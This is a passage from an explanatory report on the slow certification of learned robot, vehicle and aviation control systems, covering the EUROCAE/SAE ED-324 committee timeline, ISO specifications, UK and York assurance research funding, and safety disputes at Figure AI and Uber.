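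Waymo also has a commercial reason to criticise simpler designs. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo's design shows that separate checks are practical in a large fleet, but not how common they are elsewhere.

### When the part has the same requirements as the whole

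York's work on reinforcement learning identified a less obvious drawback of giving a policy more control, which is that its requirements overlap more with those of the whole machine. Normally, engineers translate a requirement for the whole machine into a narrower one for each part, so "do not hit pedestrians" becomes "find people within 50 m". In York's delivery vehicle, the policy's requirements were the same as the vehicle's. If a policy only steers, ordinary software can still be responsible for braking.

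The overlap would change what a supplier can promise, though the York researchers did not discuss suppliers. A company that sells pedestrian detectors can state a range and an error, check both on its own images, and leave the car maker to work out whether the brakes are good enough. ISO 26262 has a procedure for developing a part before anyone knows what vehicle it will go into, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) suggests this procedure might suit perception.

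A company that sells a policy would have to promise that the customer's robot won't hit things. Keeping that promise depends on the robot's brakes, sensors and load, which the customer chooses. If the customer fits a heavier gripper, the promise may no longer hold. So either the supplier sells the complete robot, or the customer repeats the tests on every robot model.

Different requirements for a part and the whole machine also help assessors, because checking both gives two chances to notice a mistake. When the requirements are the same, the second check may repeat the errors of the first, as when both York teams compared an average with a limit on each mission. The aviation committee's draft standard also relies on giving a bounded learned part its own requirements, but for a policy that lands an aeroplane by itself, the requirement would be to land the aeroplane safely.

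Spanfelner and colleagues suggested that outside assessors evaluate a supplier's testing process instead of its algorithm, and eventually use standard tests for each type of sensor. Such tests could help a car maker compare detectors, but a standard test for policies would also need a standard robot.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | What people must be able to write down | Must the learned part be separate? | What would count against the approach |
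|---|---|---|---|
| Readable decisions | The plans and rules themselves | Yes, limited to jobs such as recognition | Learned policies prove safer than the best hand-written plans at the same job |
| Learning assurance | Measurable requirements and operating conditions | Yes, as a part with its own requirements | Approved parts fail within their stated conditions far more often than tests predicted |
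| Safety cases | Claims that evidence could disprove | No, though it simplifies the argument | Competent assessors often reach opposite verdicts on the same case |
| Run-time guards | What the machine must never do | Yes, including the information the guard uses | Guards work as designed but miss serious accidents |
| Proof | Formulas about inputs and outputs | No, but perception must reduce to something the formulas can describe | Networks cause harm without breaking any proved property |
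| Measured record | Which outcomes count as harm | No | Good records often fail to predict how the next version behaves |

Some of this evidence already exists. Waymo's school-bus fault counts against relying on the record alone, because an update undid behaviour that had worked before. On most measures, Julian and colleagues' collision-avoidance network did better than the table it copied, but a program had calculated that table, so the result is weak evidence about hand-written plans. Römer and colleagues' test of a filter on a robot arm supports guards, but the filter had independent measurements of where people were. A household robot may have to get that information from a learned model.

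## How committees, funding and professional divides shaped the response

Technical obstacles would have slowed the certification of learned policies no matter who was in charge, but committees, grants and company priorities may have slowed it further. A rough way to judge their effect is to check whether approval came sooner in cases where one of these factors was absent.

### The aviation committee's calendar

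EUROCAE announced its AI group on 19 June 2019. EUROCAE's *New working group* (2019) says the group's first task was to compare existing standards with the needs of AI and report within six months. SAE International issued that report on 30 April 2021, more than 22 months after the announcement. This is the clearest evidence of institutional delay, because the group only had to read existing standards and explain where they fell short, which required no scientific breakthrough. The pandemic may explain some of the lost time, since Olivio's *AI in aviation* (2024) dates the first joint plenary to March 2020.

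In February 2021, *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) gave 2022 as the target for the first issue of the standard and 2024 for the second. The committee missed both dates while robot learning advanced quickly.

| Year | Aviation committee | Robot learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Forms in June | OpenAI trains a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube |
| 2022 | Misses its target for the first issue | Google presents RT-1, a policy trained on about 130,000 demonstrations |
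| 2023 | Works towards draft 5B | A drone trained by reinforcement learning wins most of its races against champion pilots |
| 2024 | Misses its target for the second issue | Researchers release OpenVLA |
| 2025 | Receives about 1,800 comments on its first ballot | Physical Intelligence's π0.5 tidies rooms in homes absent from its training data |

The two columns measure different things. A research team can publish once a robot succeeds often enough to be interesting, while the committee has to agree on what makes a component safe enough for an aircraft. The gap is still wide for reinforcement learning. The racing drone's developers published their results in August 2023, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require as due on 30 June 2027. That document will be a study of gaps rather than a standard, as was the one the committee began with in 2019.

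The first SAE ballot closed on 7 April 2025. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,800 comments would take 300 hours, or about six hours a week until the second ballot, which SAE International and EUROCAE planned for March 2026. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a separate public consultation that invited non-members to comment too, so the committee had a second set of objections to answer.

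The target date for publishing the standard moved from June 2026 to the third quarter in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and then to 31 December on the group's page. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the standard was still unpublished on 2 October. The December date may be just a placeholder, because the group's page also dates the committee's first report to 31 December 2020, four months before SAE issued it.

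The scope of the first issue narrowed as its schedule was delayed. The 2021 plan was to cover "offline learning", meaning training that ends before deployment, which could have included a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The current draft covers only supervised learning. SAE Update (2024) called the first issue a "minimum viable product" and reported that members had spent the previous few years resolving conflicting views.

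Seven and a half years is slow for aviation, but not extraordinarily so:

| Document | Group formed | Published or due | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, the revised software standard | 2004–05 | December 2011 | About 7 years |
| ED-321, endurance of hybrid-electric propulsion | 2019 | Early 2024 | Under 5 years |
| ED-80 revision, electronic hardware | 2024 | Due 2028 | About 4 years |
| ED-324, machine learning | June 2019 | Due December 2026 | 7.5 years |

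The propulsion document, ED-321, is the most useful comparison with ED-324, since EUROCAE formed the groups responsible for them in the same year, each to deal with a new technology. EASA proposed to accept ED-321 about ten months after it came out, so EUROCAE can move faster on an unfamiliar subject. But ED-321 covers only how to show that a propulsion system will last, and engineers had long experience of testing this by running engines for hundreds of hours. ED-324 has to cover a whole development process for components whose reliability is much harder to establish.

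Experts from member organisations write these standards alongside their ordinary jobs. EUROCAE has 12 staff for 48 active groups and almost 150 standards in development, and one programme manager looks after all four of its software groups. More staff might have saved months of administration, but they could not have settled how much evidence a trained network needs.

Car makers took a quicker route, the *publicly available specification*, which ISO can issue before experts reach the wider agreement that a full standard requires. The specification normally lasts three years, with one possible extension, and ISO must then turn it into a standard or withdraw it. ISO 21448 began this way in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024, two years before the latest target for ED-324, so engineers could start using and criticising it while work continued.

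A specification alone does not get anything approved. The aviation committee wants regulators to recognise its standard as a means of compliance, so both regulators and the industry must agree to it. The delay matters less than the dates suggest, because EASA's proposed rules already refer to the ED-324 draft. EASA has also moved ahead on its own, releasing draft guidance on reinforcement learning in June 2026, a year before the committee's gap analysis is due.

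If the committee had published its first issue on time, the developer of a runway detector for an alert pilot might have gained about four years. But the developer of a policy that lands an aeroplane alone would have gained very little, because nobody in 2022 had an accepted way to show that such a policy was safe enough for Level A. Committee delay therefore held back learned perception in less critical roles much more than learned decision-making in critical ones.

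### Who takes part

By early 2021 the joint committee included more than 500 engineers, researchers and AI scientists. Gabreau and colleagues listed members from aircraft, drone and engine makers, airlines, technology suppliers, and regulators from the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil. Fewer people attended meetings. About 40 went to the December 2023 plenary in Brazil, and more than 100 joined online.

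Most of the known leaders work for established companies. EUROCAE's two chairs in 2021 worked for Airbus and Thales, and so do the present ones. Olivio, a vice chair on the SAE side, works for the aircraft maker Embraer. Universities also take part, and EUROCAE has interviewed one academic member, Zamira Daw of the University of Stuttgart, about a use case for the standard.

There is little evidence that large companies used the committee to keep newcomers out. The draft covers uncrewed aircraft, and anyone could register to comment on it. Start-ups and drone makers do often find the existing software standards dense and hard to turn into engineering tasks, according to EUROCAE. In 2023 EUROCAE formed a separate group to write a lighter standard for lower-risk aircraft. That group also wants to define how developers can use AI in such aircraft without the full burden of rules meant for airliners.

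Robot-learning researchers and certification specialists mostly publish in different places. The Conference on Robot Learning is a main outlet for robot learning, while safety engineers often publish at SAFECOMP and verification researchers at Computer Aided Verification. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit discussions with members of the aviation committee, cites aviation standards, SAFECOMP papers and general machine-learning textbooks. One paper can't show how common this pattern is, and nobody appears to have published a count of how often the fields cite each other. Tambon and colleagues' review of 217 papers can't provide one, because they selected papers for their relevance to certification.

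Some researchers worked on both learned policies and their verification. Julian and Kochenderfer helped to build the collision-avoidance network for drones, and they also co-wrote the Reluplex paper, which introduced the tool that proved properties of that network. By 2017, then, people who understood the policy and people who understood the proofs were working together on a problem that mattered in aviation. Their collaboration started a productive research field, but it did not get a network approved, and RTCA put the lookup table in its standard instead.

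EASA has tried to bring the groups closer. In 2022 it set up a scientific committee of 11 outside experts, and EASA (2024) lists "Connecting Academia with EASA" among the committee's three areas of work. The agency's conference in September 2026 included research on reinforcement learning. The conference also featured ten finalists that EASA chose from 50 AI systems submitted by developers. The three that Ryan describes help people with their work: one compares options for a flight crew, one analyses safety reports and one assists engineers with certification. If the other entries were similar, there was not yet much demand in aviation for approving a policy that acts alone.

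### What happened when the hub grants ended

Funding for the four British hubs ended in the early 2020s, but some of the researchers and partnerships carried on. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, who helped write RAIN's white paper, now work in CRADLE, a research centre that the University of Manchester runs with the engineering company Amentum. Fisher is its academic director and Dennis leads its academic work on assurance.

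Contact with regulators also continued after the grants ended. Abeywickrama and colleagues list six bodies at CRADLE's workshop in September 2024, including ONR, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Health and Safety Executive. The participants wanted developers to begin a safety case early in the design, while changing the robot is still cheap. When discussing a railway inspection robot, they noted that the lack of established standards makes approval harder. The organisers kept the regulators' answers anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether the nuclear and aviation authorities disagreed.

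The fate of the tools is less clear. In 2023 Anderson and Dennis still described the hubs' model checker for rational agents as academic software, unsuited to safety-critical work. Research funders usually reward new results, and rebuilding a working prototype to industrial standards produces few. There seems to be no published account of where the rest of the hubs' staff went, so the loss of expertise is hard to estimate.

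York had steadier funding. According to AAIP (2018), its programme began in January 2018 with a five-year contract, £10 million from the Lloyd's Register Foundation and about £2 million from the university. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* reports 26 demonstration projects by the time the programme ended in 2023. The same partners launched a successor in spring 2024, which Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes as a £10 million partnership.

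Interrupted funding was probably not the main obstacle, because York had nearly continuous support for seven years and did not get much further than the hubs. That support helped it produce better methods, AMLAS and SACE, which developers have used on real systems. But at the end of those seven years, Paterson and colleagues still did not know how to set precise safety metrics for a learned component.

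### What assessors could see

An assessor may also lack access to the policy and its training data. Participants in the Manchester workshop wanted documents describing how developers had built, tested and validated a system, and they expected off-the-shelf parts to cause trouble. The nuclear robot they discussed used a commercial vehicle from AgileX. Someone who buys a robot with a learned policy already installed may have no right to the training data, and so can't give it to an assessor.

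Assessors' access to company records varies greatly between industries. Applicants for aircraft certification have to open their records to assessors, but American car makers can sell supervised driving software without doing so. The public may learn little after a crash, as Tesla's redacted crash reports show.

OpenVLA is a partial test of how much access matters. Its developers published the model's parameters, and the robot demonstrations it learned from are also public, although the text used to train its underlying language model is not. An assessor can therefore run the policy on any input and inspect most of the robot data. This access helps assessment by making independent testing possible, but it doesn't solve the main problem, which is that the parameters are hard to interpret.

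### Disputes between safety staff and developers

Robot companies have far more money than the researchers who study how to assure their products. The humanoid-robot company Figure AI announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion, roughly sixty times the budget of York's first programme. In November, its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in a federal court in California, alleging that it had fired him days after he made his most direct safety complaints. According to the lawsuit, he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also alleged that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure said that it had fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

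The dispute is about whether the company did enough with existing methods, and a complaint and a company statement can't establish who was right. The alleged danger is excessive force, which engineers can limit without understanding the policy, as they do for factory arms. Even if every allegation were true, then, the case would not show that learned policies are impossible to certify.

In an earlier case, a manager at Uber emailed executives to warn that the company's test cars were regularly having accidents and that some operators lacked proper training. Days later, in March 2018, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. After the email became public that December, Uber said its whole team was focused on returning to the road safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the immediate cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and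 that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks had contributed.

These two cases suggest that commercial pressure can affect how carefully a company tests its robots. They are too few to show how often that happens, and disputes settled privately may never become public. Neither case involved a developer that wanted certification and could not get it.

### Whether slow change makes aircraft safe

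Some of the slowness may be useful. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) addresses a puzzle left by Butler and Finelli's work. Tests and calculations can't establish in advance that a new airliner is as reliable as regulators require, yet airliners in service seem to be that reliable. Downer looks for the explanation outside the tests.

Aircraft manufacturers change their designs cautiously, so each new airliner closely resembles older ones. Airlines fly those older aircraft for many millions of hours, investigators study what goes wrong, and manufacturers correct the faults and apply the lessons to the next design. Manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to do this, since airlines and passengers can avoid an aircraft with a bad record. Predictions about a new model are believable mainly because most of its design comes from older aircraft. Downer, in *Rational Accidents*, argues that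 other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, can't achieve the same reliability just by copying aviation's tests.

*Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, an older study, supports part of this account. It describes how manufacturers examine the delays, cancellations, maintenance problems and accidents of earlier models before designing a new one. Engineers can learn from failures that kill nobody. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. Downer calls this a very close call in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, because the seats beside the hole happened to be empty.

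Frequent software updates make this kind of learning harder. A company with 1,000 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would need 150 days to log three million hours. If no serious failures occurred in that time, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below one per million hours. If it releases a new version every month, each version runs for only 600,000 hours, and the same test can only show a rate below five per million. The company must then either show that hours logged on earlier versions still apply to the new one or run a fleet five times as large.

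When a driverless car makes a mistake, its maker can correct the whole fleet within weeks, whereas airlines may need years to replace a faulty part. This speed is a real advantage, and a developer could argue that it makes fast updates a better way of learning. Downer's argument allows for fast corrections, but it depends on each one leaving most of the proven design unchanged. Retraining a network often changes too much of the design to meet that condition, which replacing a bracket usually meets.

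New software can make past experience with conventional aircraft less useful in the same way. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after new software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Earlier versions of the 737 had flown for half a century without that software, so their record couldn't show whether it was safe.

Many people in aviation see caution as the protection that certification is supposed to provide. Roboff, the SAE committee's chairman, wrote in *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that nobody would rewrite the industry's approach overnight. Gupta's *Research summary* (2020) describes a study that presents aviation as a model for other industries because it has adopted AI in a measured way, beginning with uses that are not critical to safety. On this view, a late standard does less harm than a permissive one that regulators have to withdraw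 after a crash.

That argument is a good reason to keep learned policies out of critical roles until there is enough evidence, but it is a weaker defence of the committee's slow schedule, because drafting a standard produces no operating experience. Waiting adds evidence only if developers meanwhile operate learned components where a failure would do little damage, and report what goes wrong. Special conditions and individual agreements, such as the FAA's on the altitude-recommending network, let a few developers start. Others had no recognised standard to follow, even for low-risk components. The delay may have postponed some of the operating experience that EASA wants before it considers learned components for more critical functions.
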